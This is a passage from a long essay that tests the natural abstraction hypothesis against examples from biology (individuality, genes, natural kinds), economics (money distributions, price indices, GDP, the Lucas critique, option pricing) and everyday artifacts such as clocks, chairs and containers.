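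Bourrat (2023), in *A coarse-graining account of individuality*, accepts that such choices are unavoidable. He counts a group as an individual if treating it as one reduces the computation a prediction needs and allows predictions that would otherwise be out of reach. He describes a model by Eric Libby and colleagues in which two species of fungus and two of algae can form lichens. When computing power is limited, tracking whole lichens is an effective though less accurate way to predict the population. An observer with more computing power could track the fungi and algae separately. Bourrat therefore calls individuals quasi-ontological, meaning that in most contexts it makes sense to treat them as if they existed independently of their parts. Hardly any practical predictions about a tiger would favour tracking its cells instead, whereas many about a lichen would favour tracking its partners,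 which can often disperse separately.

### Genes without agreed edges

Early geneticists pictured genes as beads on a string. They took a gene to be the smallest piece of a chromosome that could mutate, the smallest that could separate from its neighbours during reproduction, and the smallest that had an effect of its own. In the 1950s Seymour Benzer, working with viruses that infect bacteria, showed that these were different units. He found many mutations within a single unit of function and could separate them from one another.

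Genes can overlap. In 1977 Frederick Sanger's group published the genome of the virus φX174, in which one gene lies entirely inside another. Cells read DNA in groups of three letters, so starting one letter later gives a different protein. The same year, groups led by Phillip Sharp and Richard Roberts discovered split genes, in which long stretches of DNA separate pieces of the coding sequence. The cell later removes these stretches and can often join the remaining pieces in several ways. The fruit fly has about 14,000 protein-coding genes, and one of them, *Dscam1*, has four sets of alternative pieces, so it alone could produce 12 × 48 × 33 × 2 = 38,016 different proteins.

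Regulatory sequences make a gene's boundaries even harder to locate. A short stretch of human DNA helps to switch on *Sonic hedgehog*, a gene that shapes the growing hand, and changing a single letter in this stretch can produce extra fingers. It lies inside a different gene, about a million letters away from *Sonic hedgehog*. The stretch belongs to *Sonic hedgehog* if a gene includes everything that affects its product, but to the other gene if a gene is a continuous piece of chromosome. In 2007 Mark Gerstein and colleagues proposed defining a gene as the set of sequences that encode a group of related products, which leaves regulatory sequences out.

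Evolutionary biologists often use the word "gene" differently. For George Williams and later Richard Dawkins, a gene was any stretch of DNA that lasts long enough for natural selection to act on it. Such stretches are broken up by crossing over, in which a pair of chromosomes exchange segments. In humans, the chance of a crossover between two adjacent letters of DNA is about one in 100 million per generation. A stretch of 10,000 letters therefore stays in one piece for about 10,000 generations on average, and a stretch of a million letters for about 100. How long a gene can be depends on how many generations you want it to last, much as the information that survives in the line of copyists depends on how far along you look.

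Most human crossovers occur in narrow hotspots, and the letters between two hotspots tend to be inherited together. Variants within such a block are therefore redundant, unlike variants far apart, and geneticists use this to infer letters they haven't sequenced from others nearby. But the hotspots don't mark the edges of molecular genes, and humans and chimpanzees share almost none of them.

The two definitions can divide the same DNA very differently. Some male ruffs, which are wading birds, carry a stretch of 4.5 million DNA letters that is reversed relative to the usual chromosome. Crossing over rarely works there, so birds inherit the stretch as a unit. It gives males a distinctive plumage and way of courting. An evolutionary biologist can count the whole stretch as one gene, but a molecular biologist would count around a hundred genes in it.

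Molecular biologists agree about most human protein-coding genes. Their catalogues all list about 20,000 and differ by hundreds, because the cell's machinery recognises where a protein-coding sequence starts and stops. Similarly, a scientist studying Flack's macaques can look for the summary that the animals themselves use. The catalogues differ by many thousands for sequences that produce RNA but no protein.

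### Mechanisms, individuals and many classifications

Richard Boyd described natural kinds as homeostatic property clusters, groups of properties that some mechanism tends to keep together. No single property is essential, so a tiger without stripes is still a tiger. The mechanisms that keep stripes, claws and tiger DNA together include interbreeding and common descent.

Of the main positions, this one fits natural coarse-graining best. The mechanism explains why one part of a tiger helps you predict another, and why someone who had never heard of tigers could discover the cluster. It also explains why clusters blur where the mechanism weakens, as they do among partly isolated irises. But Carl Craver objected in 2009 that the facts don't always determine where one mechanism stops and another begins. In bacteria, for example, gene exchange and a shared way of life both hold clusters together,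 but not necessarily the same clusters.

Michael Ghiselin and David Hull argued in the 1970s that a species is an individual, a particular thing with a beginning and an end, rather than a kind. On this view, tigers are parts of their species, as cells are parts of a tiger. An animal on another planet that matched a tiger in every detail would not be a tiger, whereas any atom with 79 protons is gold. This is compatible with natural abstraction, because a natural latent can belong to one particular thing, like the direction of magnetisation in one magnet. But it does limit convergence, because distant aliens could discover gold on their own but would need some contact with Earth to form the concept of a tiger.

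John Dupré denies that there is a single correct way to classify organisms. His "promiscuous realism" holds that many classifications are equally legitimate, as long as each is based on real similarities that matter for some purpose. Botanists long placed onions and garlic in the lily family, but cooks and florists had no reason to follow them. Dupré's view is what one would expect if biological summaries are choice-relative.

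Dupré's view seems weaker than Boyd's for tigers, because geneticists, hunters and zookeepers ask different questions about tigers but classify nearly the same animals as tigers. Dupré's view fits genes better, because the copying machinery, the protein-making machinery and crossing over each divide the DNA in a different place.

He also has a good case in trees, one of Wentworth's own examples. Trees are not a single evolutionary branch, because many separate plant lineages evolved tall woody trunks, largely in competition for light. That competition is a mechanism of the kind Boyd had in mind, but it doesn't produce a sharp boundary between trees and other plants. Some people count palms as trees and others don't, and the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization defines a forest partly by whether its trees can reach five metres. A limit of four or six metres would have served almost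 as well, and foresters could also move the limit by a few centimetres. To keep his claim that "tree" has no near-identical natural rivals, Wentworth would therefore have to show that such variants are less natural than the concept most people share.

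## Prices, GDP and other aggregates that react to their use

Pensions, wages and bond payments may change when a statistics office changes its formula for inflation, whereas a forester who changes the minimum height at which a plant counts as a tree doesn't change how any plant grows. The inflation case is an example of reflexivity, in which people's use or knowledge of a social quantity changes how it behaves.

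Economies resemble the systems that statistical mechanics describes well, in that millions of people each deal with a small number of others, and economists describe the result with a few aggregates, such as the price level, the unemployment rate and gross domestic product (GDP). But economies have poor scale separation, because one firm can be large enough to noticeably affect a national statistic. If firms were equal in size and their ups and downs were independent, the changes would nearly cancel out. Xavier Gabaix calculated in 2011 that in an economy of a million such firms, each with output that varies by 12% a year, total output would vary by 12%/√1,000,000, or 0.012%. Real economies vary by one or two per cent. Part of the difference comes from events that affect everyone at once, such as a rise in the price of oil. But Gabaix also found that the separate fortunes of the hundred largest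 American firms explained about a third of the variation in growth.

### Conserved money

In *Statistical mechanics of money*, Drăgulescu and Yakovenko (2000) argued that money in a closed economy is conserved, like the energy of an isolated gas. When one person pays another, the second gains exactly what the first loses. Goods such as bread aren't conserved, because people make and consume them.

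Suppose that knowing how much money one person holds tells you nothing about how much a stranger holds. The probability that they hold m₁ and m₂ is then P(m₁)P(m₂). If payments eventually make every division of the same total equally likely, this product can depend only on m₁ + m₂. That requires an exponential distribution,

P(m) = C e^(−m/T),

where T is the average amount per person. If the average is £1,000, 63% of people have less than the average and the richest tenth hold 33% of the money, even if everyone started with the same amount.

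This result requires a limit on how far people can go into debt. Without one, the distribution never settles down, according to *Econophysics, Statistical Mechanics Approach to* (2007). *Statistical mechanics approach to the probability distribution of money* (2010) adds that the central bank must issue new money slowly compared with the rate at which payments spread it around.

The rules for payments also have to be symmetric in time, so that each payment is as likely as the one that would undo it. *Applications of statistical mechanics to economics* (2012) reports that rules with this symmetry produce the same exponential whatever their other details. A rule that the loser of each encounter pays a tenth of his money breaks the symmetry. If two people start with £100 each, the loser pays £10. The winner now has £110 and would pay £11 if he lost the next encounter, so no single payment takes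 them back to £100 each.

Most of the evidence is about income. *Statistical mechanics of money, debt, and energy consumption* (2010) reports that income follows an exponential distribution for about 97% of people and a power law, which allows for much larger incomes, for the other 3%. The exception matters because an exponential distribution for everyone would give the richest 3% only 13.5% of all income, and by most estimates the richest 1% of Americans alone receive about that much or more.

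The theory also describes money rather than income. Money in circulation may be roughly conserved, but income is not. In 2006 the economists Mauro Gallegati, Steve Keen, Thomas Lux and Paul Ormerod objected that models of pure exchange leave out production. Banks also create money when they lend. The distribution of balances in a large bank would be a more direct test. The exponential is a success for a model with so few ingredients, but it is weak evidence for this particular mechanism, because any process that randomly spreads a fixed total over people who can't go below zero may produce it.

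### One consumer in place of millions

Economists often replace all of a country's consumers with one "representative" consumer who has their total income. In 1953 William Gorman worked out when this is exact. Each consumer i must buy an amount of each good equal to

aᵢ(p) + b(p) mᵢ,

where p stands for all the prices and mᵢ is the consumer's income. The first term can differ from person to person, but b(p) must be the same for everyone. In other words, at given prices, rich and poor must spend an extra pound in the same way. Total demand then depends on total income and not on who has it.

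If a poor household would spend 40p of an extra pound on food and a rich one 10p, moving £100 from the rich household to the poor one raises spending on food by £30. Total income hasn't changed, so no representative consumer could account for the difference. Household surveys usually show this kind of pattern. The United Nations' *Chapter 1*, a 2024 draft introduction to the international manual for national accounts, notes that economic theory predicts that the distribution of income affects total consumption.

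One might hope that rational behaviour by individuals would still force total demand into a convenient shape. In the 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed how little it does. They studied excess demand, the amount of each good that people want to buy minus the amount that others want to sell. If everyone is rational in the usual textbook sense, total excess demand has three properties:

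- It changes continuously as prices change.
- It stays the same if every price doubles.
- Its total value, added up over all goods, is zero, because people pay for what they buy with what they sell.

Sonnenschein, Mantel and Debreu proved that, as long as no price is close to zero, any function with these three properties is the total excess demand of some economy of rational consumers. Demand for a good can therefore rise with its price, and an economy can have many sets of prices at which all its markets clear.

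The theorem lets a theorist choose everyone's tastes and possessions freely, but demand in real populations may be more regular. In 1983 Werner Hildenbrand showed that if everyone has the same demand function, and each higher level of income is less common than the one below it, total demand for a good falls when its price rises. In 1962 Gary Becker had considered consumers who spend all their money but choose at random between tea and coffee, with every affordable split equally likely. Someone with income m buys m/(2p) cups of coffee on average at price p, so doubling the price halves average purchases. These consumers satisfy Gorman's condition even though they aren't rational. A spending limit and large numbers of consumers produce a simple aggregate, much as constraints and large numbers do in a gas, but only because Becker made everyone choose in the same way.

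### Four inflation rates from two drinks

Even a complete record of every purchase does not determine how much prices have risen overall. Suppose people buy only tea and coffee, and the price of coffee doubles.

| | Price in year 1 | Cups in year 1 | Price in year 2 | Cups in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | £1 | 10 | £1 | 16 |
| Coffee | £1 | 10 | £2 | 4 |

The Laspeyres index uses the first year's purchases, which cost £20 in year 1 and would cost £30 in year 2, a rise of 50%. The Paasche index uses the second year's purchases, which cost £24 but would have cost £20 a year earlier, a rise of 20%. Two other indices are designed to treat the years evenly. The Fisher index is the geometric mean of the first two, and the Törnqvist index is a geometric mean of the price changes, weighted by each drink's average share of spending over the two years.

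| Index | Inflation | Change in spending after inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Laspeyres | 50% | −20% |
| Paasche | 20% | 0% |
| Fisher | 34.2% | −10.6% |
| Törnqvist | 33.5% | −10.1% |

The economy shrank by a fifth, a tenth or not at all, depending on how output is measured. Inflation was zero for someone who drinks only tea and 100% for someone who drinks only coffee.

Some of these four answers are better than others. If people's tastes haven't changed and rich and poor divide their spending between the drinks in the same proportions, the true rise in the cost of living must lie between the Paasche and Laspeyres figures. The Fisher and Törnqvist indices use different formulas but both fall near the middle of that range, which is a modest example of convergence. When prices change by only a few per cent a year, all four figures are much closer together. In the United States, the ordinary consumer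 price index has tended to rise about a quarter of a percentage point a year faster than a version that allows for people switching between goods. Over twenty years, that adds up to about 5%.

An index can also depend on how prices reached their current levels. Suppose that in year 3, the price of coffee returns to £1. The year-2 purchases, which cost £24, would now cost £20. A statistician who links the two Laspeyres steps multiplies 1.5 by 20/24 and gets 1.25, so the index ends 25% higher although every price is back where it started. The energy of a gas, by contrast, depends only on the gas's present state. Linking Fisher indices avoids the problem in this example if people also return to their old purchases, but not in general.

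Some formulas stay in use because contracts refer to them. Britain's Retail Prices Index uses arithmetic averages for some goods. If a price doubles in one shop and halves in another, the arithmetic average of the price ratios, 2 and 0.5, is 1.25, which implies 25% inflation, while a geometric average implies none. In 2013 the UK Statistics Authority stopped recognising the index as a National Statistic, but the government had already sold bonds with payments that rise in line with it. Predicting the government's interest bill therefore requires following this index, however poorly it measures prices.

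### What counts towards GDP

GDP is the value of what a country produces, minus the goods and services it uses up in production. To calculate it, statisticians must decide what counts as production. Their rules are in the System of National Accounts, an international standard revised in 2025. The United Nations' draft introduction calls the boundary around production "a compromise, but a deliberate one".

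GDP includes cleaning that people pay for, but not the cleaning they do in their own homes. If two neighbours each paid the other £100 a week to clean, GDP would rise by £10,400 a year without any extra cleaning. GDP does include vegetables that a family grows to eat, because the family could still decide to sell them after the harvest. People who live in homes they own also count as producing housing for themselves.

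The draft gives practical reasons for excluding unpaid housework. Adding large estimated values for work that is never sold would make it harder to see what is happening in markets. In labour statistics, anyone engaged in production counts as working, so if housework were production, almost nobody could be counted as unemployed.

Other boundaries divide familiar activities. A welding course counts as consumption and adds to GDP if you pay for it, but if your employer pays, it counts as a cost of production and doesn't. Mending a factory roof is also a cost, but a major improvement to it is an investment. The draft acknowledges that some analysts find this last distinction indefensible.

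The 2025 revision moved several boundaries. As Singh (2024), in *2025 SNA*, summarised one change, the old rules counted a database as an asset but not the information in it, and the new ones count both. SNA News' *Towards the 2025 SNA* (2024) describes three other changes that affect output:

- The value of services that nobody sells, such as most government services, will include a return on the capital they use.
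- A new way of valuing the services of central banks will raise the measured output of financial companies.
- Net domestic product, which already subtracts wear and tear on machines, will also subtract the minerals and other natural resources a country uses up. GDP will not.

The UN's Statistical Commission rejected a proposal to count marketing assets, citing conceptual and practical problems, and left the question for further research. A company's spending on its reputation therefore does not count as investment, even though the same amount spent on gathering data for use in production does.

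These decisions affect the level of GDP much more than its growth. The Living Library, an online research digest, carries an estimate that American businesses invested $84 billion in producing their own data in 2002 and $186 billion in 2021, just under 0.8% of GDP in each year. Including this investment would therefore have raised GDP by almost the same proportion in both years and barely changed the growth between them. The United Nations compared early estimates from Australia, Canada, the Netherlands and the United States, and these also showed a noticeable effect on the level of GDP and a very small one on its growth.

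Even a small change in the level of GDP can have consequences. European Union rules limit government deficits to 3% of GDP. None of the revisions directly changes the deficit, but if counting data raised GDP by 0.8%, a deficit of 3% of GDP would become 2.98%.

The UN Economic and Social Council's *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025), the resolution adopting the new standard, passed without a vote. A United Nations working group has suggested 2029–2030 as a target for implementing it. National statisticians will then calculate GDP in much the same way because they agreed to. Physicists can calculate the same energy for a gas without such an agreement, and no committee could have decided to leave out the energy of the slower molecules.

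### Lucas's suppliers

In the 1960s many economists thought that governments could raise output and lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. In past data, unemployment had tended to be lower when inflation was higher, a relation known as the Phillips curve. In *Some International Evidence on Output-Inflation Tradeoffs* (1973), Robert Lucas proposed an explanation of this relation that implied it would weaken if governments relied on it.

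Imagine a baker who finds that bread sells for 4% more than she expected. If people want more bread, she should bake more. If all prices are rising, including those she pays, she should not. She can see the price of bread but not yet the general price level, so she has to guess. Let τ² be the variance of individual prices around the general level, and σ² the variance of unexpected changes in the general level. Her best guess attributes a fraction

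θ = τ²/(σ² + τ²)

of the surprise to the demand for bread. Across the whole economy, an unexpected rise of 1% in the general price level then raises output by θγ per cent, where γ measures how strongly suppliers respond to a price rise that they know to be specific to their own goods.

If both variances are 1, θ is 0.5, and the baker attributes two percentage points of the 4% to the demand for bread. If the variance of general inflation rises to 9 while τ² stays at 1, θ falls to 0.1, and she attributes only 0.4 points to it. If γ is 1, a government that had studied the calmer period would expect 4% of surprise inflation to raise output by 2%. But if it produced such surprises often enough to raise the variance to 9, each would raise output by only 0.4%.

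The process partly reinforces itself, because when suppliers respond less with output, more of each swing in spending goes into prices. In this example, under Lucas's equations, the variance of general inflation rises ninefold when the variance of total spending growth rises less than fivefold, from 2.25 to 10.9. A steady increase in inflation has no effect on output, on average, once suppliers expect it.

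In 1976 Lucas extended the argument to economic models in general. A relation estimated under one policy may fail under another, because people's decisions depend on what policy they expect. This argument, known as the Lucas critique, is a serious problem for treating the Phillips curve as a natural abstraction, but it doesn't rule out a summary that holds across policies. Lucas's own model is an attempt at such a summary, which adds the two variances and γ to the description and predicts how the curve will change. Whether this works depends on whether τ² and γ stay fixed when policy changes. Lucas assumed they were roughly constant across countries.

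### How much the critique matters

Lucas tested his explanation on eighteen countries, using data from 1951 to 1967. In the United States, an extra 1% of total spending raised output by an estimated 0.91% in the same year. In Argentina, where spending was far more erratic, the figure was 0.01%, and in Paraguay 0.02%. For the other fifteen countries, it ranged from 0.29% to 0.82%.

This is dramatic, but it rests mainly on two countries. Lucas acknowledged that his sample provided only two "points", one volatile and one stable. Among the sixteen stable countries, his published figures give a weak correlation of about −0.2 between the variance of spending growth and the response of output, which has the right sign but could easily arise by chance.

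Longer histories support the claim that the relation changes with policy. In *The Phillips Curve and the Lucas Critique*, Alogoskoufis and Smith used British data from 1857 to 1987 and American data from 1892 to 1987. They found two large shifts in the behaviour of wages, one when countries abandoned the gold standard in 1914 and the other when the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates broke down in the early 1970s.

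Lucas's confused suppliers are only one possible reason for such shifts. Laurence Ball, Gregory Mankiw and David Romer argued in 1988 that average inflation matters too, because firms change their prices more often when inflation is high. Loungani and Razin found that output responded less in countries that restricted cross-border capital flows, even after they allowed for average inflation and the variability of demand. In the United States, *Demand Variability, Supply Shocks and the Output-Inflation Tradeoff* attributes part of the change in the relation to supply shocks such as energy prices, which needn't involve anyone's view of policy. If Ball, Mankiw and Romer are right, Lucas's explanation is incomplete, but a government that relies on the Phillips curve can still change it by raising inflation.

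Later research suggests that how well a model holds up after a policy change depends on the size of the change. Fernando Alvarez, Martín Beraja, Martín Gonzalez-Rozada and Pablo Andrés Neumeyer studied Argentine shop prices from 1988 to 1997, as hyperinflation gave way to stable prices. They reported in 2019 that the frequency of price changes hardly varied with inflation when inflation was low. When inflation was high, the frequency rose roughly as inflation to the power 2/3, so eight times as much inflation meant about four times as many price changes. A model with a fixed frequency of price changes could therefore work well for small policy changes at low inflation and fail badly in a hyperinflation. Glenn Rudebusch had reached a similar conclusion about American monetary policy in 2005, when he found that past policy changes were too small to shift simple forecasting equations enough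 for the usual statistical tests to detect.

Jonathon Hazell, Juan Herreño, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson (2022) tried to separate the part of the Phillips curve that shifts from the part that doesn't. They compared American states in the same period, which removes the effect of the long-run expectations about national policy that all the states share. The remaining relation between unemployment and inflation was already weak in the early 1980s and weakened only modestly afterwards. They concluded that inflation fell so sharply in the 1980s mostly because people came to expect a different monetary policy. An economist using a national Phillips curve that ignores expectations would have missed this, as the critique implies.

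In 2023 Alisdair McKay and Christian Wolf described a way to predict the effects of a new policy rule without knowing everything about how people decide. It works if the rule affects people only through the path they expect it to produce for interest rates, or for whatever else the government controls. The expected path then acts as a Markov blanket between the rule and people's decisions. Many standard models meet this condition. Lucas's 1973 model doesn't, because how much his baker infers from the price of bread depends on how erratic policy usually is, even if she expects the same path this year.

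### Prices that many people can read

Market prices are a better candidate for a natural abstraction than the Phillips curve. In Friedrich Hayek's well-known example from 1945, tin becomes scarce and the higher price leads users all over the world to economise on it, even if hardly any of them know whether a mine closed or someone found a new use for tin. The price is also highly redundant, because you can learn it from any of thousands of dealers, contracts or screens.

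This redundancy depends on communication and trade. Robert Jensen studied fishermen in Kerala, India, who began to use mobile phones between 1997 and 2001. Before that, they usually sold their catch at the nearest beach market without knowing prices elsewhere. Some markets had more fish than they could sell while others had too few, and 5–8% of the catch went to waste. With phones, fishermen could call several markets from their boats. Typical price differences between markets fell from 60–70% of the average to 15% or less, and the waste disappeared. Sardines had no single price for a distant observer to discover before the phones arrived, but afterwards the price at each beach was a good estimate of the price at the others.

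Unlike Jensen's fishermen, who didn't need a theory of prices, options traders used one, and their use of it may have helped make it accurate. An option gives its holder the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price (the strike price) on or before a later date. In 1973 Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert Merton published a formula for an option's value based on the share price, the strike price, the time left, the interest rate and the share's volatility. Traders can observe all of these except volatility, so they can also use the formula to work out the volatility implied by an option's price. If the formula is right, all options on the same share that expire on the same date should imply the same volatility.

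Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist who interviewed many of the people involved, found that early prices on the Chicago options exchange often differed considerably from the formula's. The fit then improved and was very good by the mid-1980s. Traders carried printed sheets of the formula's prices, bought options priced below them and sold those priced above, which pushed market prices towards the formula's. Trading also became cheaper and borrowing easier, which brought the market closer to the formula's assumptions. MacKenzie and his colleague Yuval Millo concluded that the theory had not simply discovered a pattern that was already there. MacKenzie calls this performativity, meaning that using a theory makes the economy more like the theory.

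Traders could not have made any formula accurate just by using it. If they had adopted one that doubled every option price, a bank could have sold them options, bought and sold the underlying shares to cover its risk, and kept the difference. The formula they did adopt lasted partly because its users were hard to exploit.

Option prices fit the Black–Scholes formula less well after 19 October 1987, when American share prices fell by about a fifth in a day. In a market with a volatility of 20% a year, that is about 18 standard deviations, which is practically impossible under the formula's assumptions. Since then, options that pay out after a large fall have usually implied a higher volatility than others. Before the crash, many large funds had been imitating such options by selling shares automatically as prices fell, a strategy based on the same theory, and their selling may have made the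 crash worse. MacKenzie suggests that in this case the use of the theory made the economy less like it.

One of Wentworth's readers pointed out in 2021 that an otherwise unnatural abstraction can become natural if influential people use it, because it then helps to predict things far away. Wentworth agreed, and the British bonds and the options formula support the point. Traders and finance ministers are parts of the world, so an alien economist who wanted to predict what they would do would have to learn their formulas, and she would have to learn them from the people who use them. If she studied another planet's economy, she might well find prices, as long as its inhabitants could trade and compare offers, but she would have no reason to expect a version of GDP that leaves out housework.

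## Artifacts, functions and value-laden concepts

Whether an hour of cleaning counts towards GDP depends on whose home it is and who pays, so you can't tell by watching the cleaner. Many everyday concepts also depend on facts outside the thing itself. A perfect forgery of a banknote would match a real one atom for atom and still not be money. Two chairs need not resemble each other physically, nor do two clocks, two weapons, or two cases of harm or unfairness. Wentworth's 2021 hypothesis was about the concepts people typically use, and a large share of those are of this kind.

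### Sundials, pendulums and quartz

A sundial has no moving parts. Its rod casts a shadow that moves as the Earth turns and the Sun crosses the sky at 15 degrees an hour. A pendulum clock counts swings, and a pendulum about a metre long takes one second to swing each way. In a quartz watch, a battery keeps a small crystal vibrating 32,768 times a second, and a circuit halves that rate fifteen times to get one pulse per second.

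Philosophers call such a category multiply realisable, meaning that physically different things can belong to it. They mostly discuss this idea in relation to minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* gives the example of pain, which might occur in a mammal's brain, a suitably programmed computer or an alien made of green slime.

No physical summary of the objects alone covers the three clocks and excludes everything that isn't a clock. They share no material, mass or energy source. A looser description, "something with a part that changes regularly", covers all three, but it also covers flagpoles, playground swings and the quartz crystals in radios. Someone could list every microstate of every clock and call the list a coarse-graining, but nothing about how the objects behave would lead an observer to that list.

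Information about the time comes closer. If you read one working clock, you can predict what the others show, so the time of day is roughly a natural latent over a roomful of working clocks. But a stopped clock is still a clock even though it carries no information about the time, and a tree's shadow carries plenty without being a clock.

An object can become a weapon without any physical change. Under an English law of 1953, an article is an offensive weapon if someone made or adapted it to cause injury, or if the person carrying it intends to use it that way. A kitchen knife carried to a picnic therefore becomes an offensive weapon if the person carrying it decides to injure someone with it.

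### Two corkscrews

The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro argued in 2000 that no single kind can be realised in several different ways. His example was two corkscrews, one with a pair of wings that you push down and the other the folding lever that waiters carry. If the differences between them matter to how they pull corks, he argued, they are two kinds of thing. If not, there is one kind, but it isn't multiply realised.

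Weiskopf (2020), in *The functional unity of special science kinds*, replies that different mechanisms can have much in common besides their function. The eyes of horseshoe crabs and mammals both use lateral inhibition, in which a brightly lit cell reduces the activity of its neighbours, which sharpens edges. Engineers have also built lateral inhibition into silicon chips. The connections form a nearly random tangle in the crab, but in mammals they run through neat layers with different types of cell and chemical messengers. Crabs and mammals nevertheless share an illusion, called Mach bands, of extra light and dark stripes where a gradual change in brightness begins and ends. Lateral inhibition is the usual explanation, although Weiskopf notes that some researchers doubt it.

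Weiskopf's other main example is the central pattern generator, a circuit that produces a regular rhythm for walking, swimming or digestion. When researchers simulated a three-neuron circuit of this kind from the lobster, they found more than 450,000 versions that closely reproduced the real circuit's rhythm. To explain how the lobster digests, we need to know that it has a pattern generator, but we often don't need to know which version.

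Many functional categories are useless, such as Weiskopf's example of "things that can be knocked over with a feather". He counts a functional category as a kind if it is an important component of good models of many different abilities, and he accepts that this is a matter of degree. His cases come from psychology and neuroscience, but clocks would also do well by this standard. For example, a model of how a railway avoids collisions by running trains to a timetable must include clocks that agree, but it need not mention quartz. Corkscrews would do badly, since few models need to include them.

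Hilary Putnam and others drew a stronger conclusion, that sciences such as psychology are independent of physics because their general explanations are lost at the level of physics. *Multiple Realizability, a Causal Perspective* (2020) takes up Elliott Sober's influential 1999 objection. Sober saw no objective reason to prefer an explanation that covers many cases over one that gives the details of a single case, since people sometimes want breadth and sometimes depth. If he is right, lateral inhibition is a real pattern that any observer could find, but whether she should use it depends on her question.

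### What the maker had in mind

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests defining an artifact as an object that someone has intentionally made for a purpose. The maker need not be human. A New Caledonian crow called Betty bent a straight piece of wire into a hook and used it to lift things.

Many philosophers think the maker's intention also settles what kind of artifact an object is. In Koslicki's summary, Amie Thomasson holds that a chair is the product of a largely successful intention to make one. The maker's concept of a chair must largely match that of earlier makers, if there were any. The psychologist Paul Bloom proposed something similar about how people classify objects, which would explain why a chair with a broken leg is still a chair.

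In *Realism and Human Kinds*, Thomasson (2003) also tests whether a kind has natural boundaries by asking whether everyone could be ignorant of, or badly wrong about, what makes something a member. Gold passes, because people used it for thousands of years before anyone knew about protons. Money fails, because a society has money only if its members accept some conditions for what counts as money, and they can't all be unaware of conditions they themselves accept.

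Thomasson points out, though, that the test gives different results for different groups, so an anthropologist can be as ignorant of an island's money as of its beetles, and can make discoveries about both. Some social facts can surprise even the people they are about. A community can be bigoted without anyone in it having a concept of bigotry, because bigotry depends on what people think of one another, not on what they think bigotry is.

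People probably don't classify artifacts by the maker's intention alone. Hampton et al. consider the evidence strong that deeper factors such as the designer's purpose matter, but they cite other studies in which people also considered appearance. In 1992 Barbara Malt and Eric Johnson described unusual objects with familiar purposes, such as a rubber sphere, pulled by dolphins, that was made to carry people across water. Many people would not call this a boat. Later use can also override the maker's intention. A milk churn that has held umbrellas in a hallway for fifty years is, for most purposes, an umbrella stand.

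### A chair at the bottom of the sea

A defender of natural abstractions can accept that the atoms of a chair don't make it a chair, but argue that the system should include the people who make and use chairs. The seat of a dining chair is usually about 45 centimetres high because that suits the length of an adult's lower leg. Someone who had never seen a human could measure a few hundred chairs in one city, predict the seat height of chairs in another, and roughly estimate the length of our lower legs.

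Human bodies and the traditions that furniture makers learn from explain most of what separately made chairs have in common, which is approximate mediation. You could also work out the relevant facts about bodies and traditions from any large batch of chairs, which is approximate redundancy. Wentworth makes much the same point about pencils. You can learn from almost any pencil that pencils have a graphite core in a wooden case, and use this to predict what other pencils are made of.

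A new chair might fall off a ship in a sealed container, rot on the seabed and never be used. If chairs were a natural category only because they help to predict where people will sit, this one would not belong. But a diver who found it could still infer from its seat height of 45 centimetres how big its intended users were. The reply therefore still holds, though it now relies on the chair's history, as Thomasson's account does.

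The reply works less well for a rock that the wind has worn into the exact shape of a chair, on a planet where nothing has ever lived. The rock carries no information about anyone's legs. Thomasson would deny that it is a chair, but an astronaut could still correctly predict that it would be comfortable to sit on. The word "chair" seems to combine two summaries, one of where an object came from and one of what a human body can do with it. On Earth they nearly always go together, so people seldom need to choose between them.

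Adding people to the system also creates a problem, because someone has to decide whether to include them. To predict what will happen to the sunken chair over the next ten years, you need to know about the wood, the shape and the water. Once you know those, it doesn't help to know that the object is a chair.

The reply can also admit too many categories. People's use of a category can make it helpful for prediction, as with the options formula, and if that were enough, every word in the dictionary would name a natural abstraction. The claim is interesting only when an observer could discover the category from the objects and from people's bodies and needs, without first learning the word.

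### Sixty containers

In a 1999 study, Malt, Steven Sloman and colleagues showed speakers of English, Spanish and Chinese 60 ordinary containers, such as bottles, jars and tubs. The speakers named the containers and sorted them by similarity. The three groups largely agreed about which containers were similar, but their names divided the containers into very different categories.

| Language | Number of different names | Largest group with one name |
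|---|---|---|
| English | 7 | 19 (*jar*) |
| Spanish | 15 | 28 (*frasco*) |
| Chinese | 5 | 40 (*ping*) |

The counts use the most common name for each container. English speakers split most of the containers between *jar*, *bottle* and *container*, while Chinese speakers used one word for two-thirds of the set.

Languages can also divide the same objects along different lines. English separates seats for one person from seats for several, so an armchair is a kind of chair and not a sofa. Chinese separates hard seats, *yizi*, from soft ones, and groups armchairs with sofas. The number of places and the softness of the seat are both facts about the furniture, and only the choice of which difference to mark with separate words is conventional.

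These results fit a modest version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, in which people notice the same similarities but their languages draw category boundaries partly by historical accident. They don't show that every observer would notice those similarities, since all the participants had human hands and probably bought similar household products.

Wentworth's view doesn't require languages to agree on boundaries. On AXRP, he compared a word to a label on a cluster of similar things. You can describe the average fish, and the main ways fish vary, without a rule that sorts every animal into fish and non-fish. He thinks whales lie at the edge of the fish cluster as well as in the mammal cluster. Fish are the better guide to the shape of a whale's body, but mammals are the better guide to its genes and metabolism, and so to most of what biologists study.

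He also accepts that some human concepts may match no natural abstraction. He suggests we could recognise them because people would use the same word but get very confused whenever they talked to each other, since no two of them would have quite the same concept. He adds that some words, especially in politics, are under social pressure to be bad abstractions.

Confusion may be good evidence that a concept is unnatural, but the container experiment suggests that many unnatural concepts cause none, so its absence is poor evidence that a concept is natural. English speakers can ask one another for a jar without confusion, although speakers of Spanish and Chinese manage well with quite different boundaries between kinds of container. Children learn from the adults around them which containers count as jars, and that is enough to keep the word useful.

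### Health, harm and fairness

To decide whether an operation harmed a patient, you have to compare how she is now with how she would have been without it, and then judge which is better. A physiologist might be able to describe both conditions in full, but the description would not include that judgement. Fairness is similar. If two people earn £100 together and one did three-quarters of the work, they could split the money equally, by work done (£75 to £25), or according to who has more children to feed. They can calculate the shares under each rule, but the calculations don't show which rule is fair.

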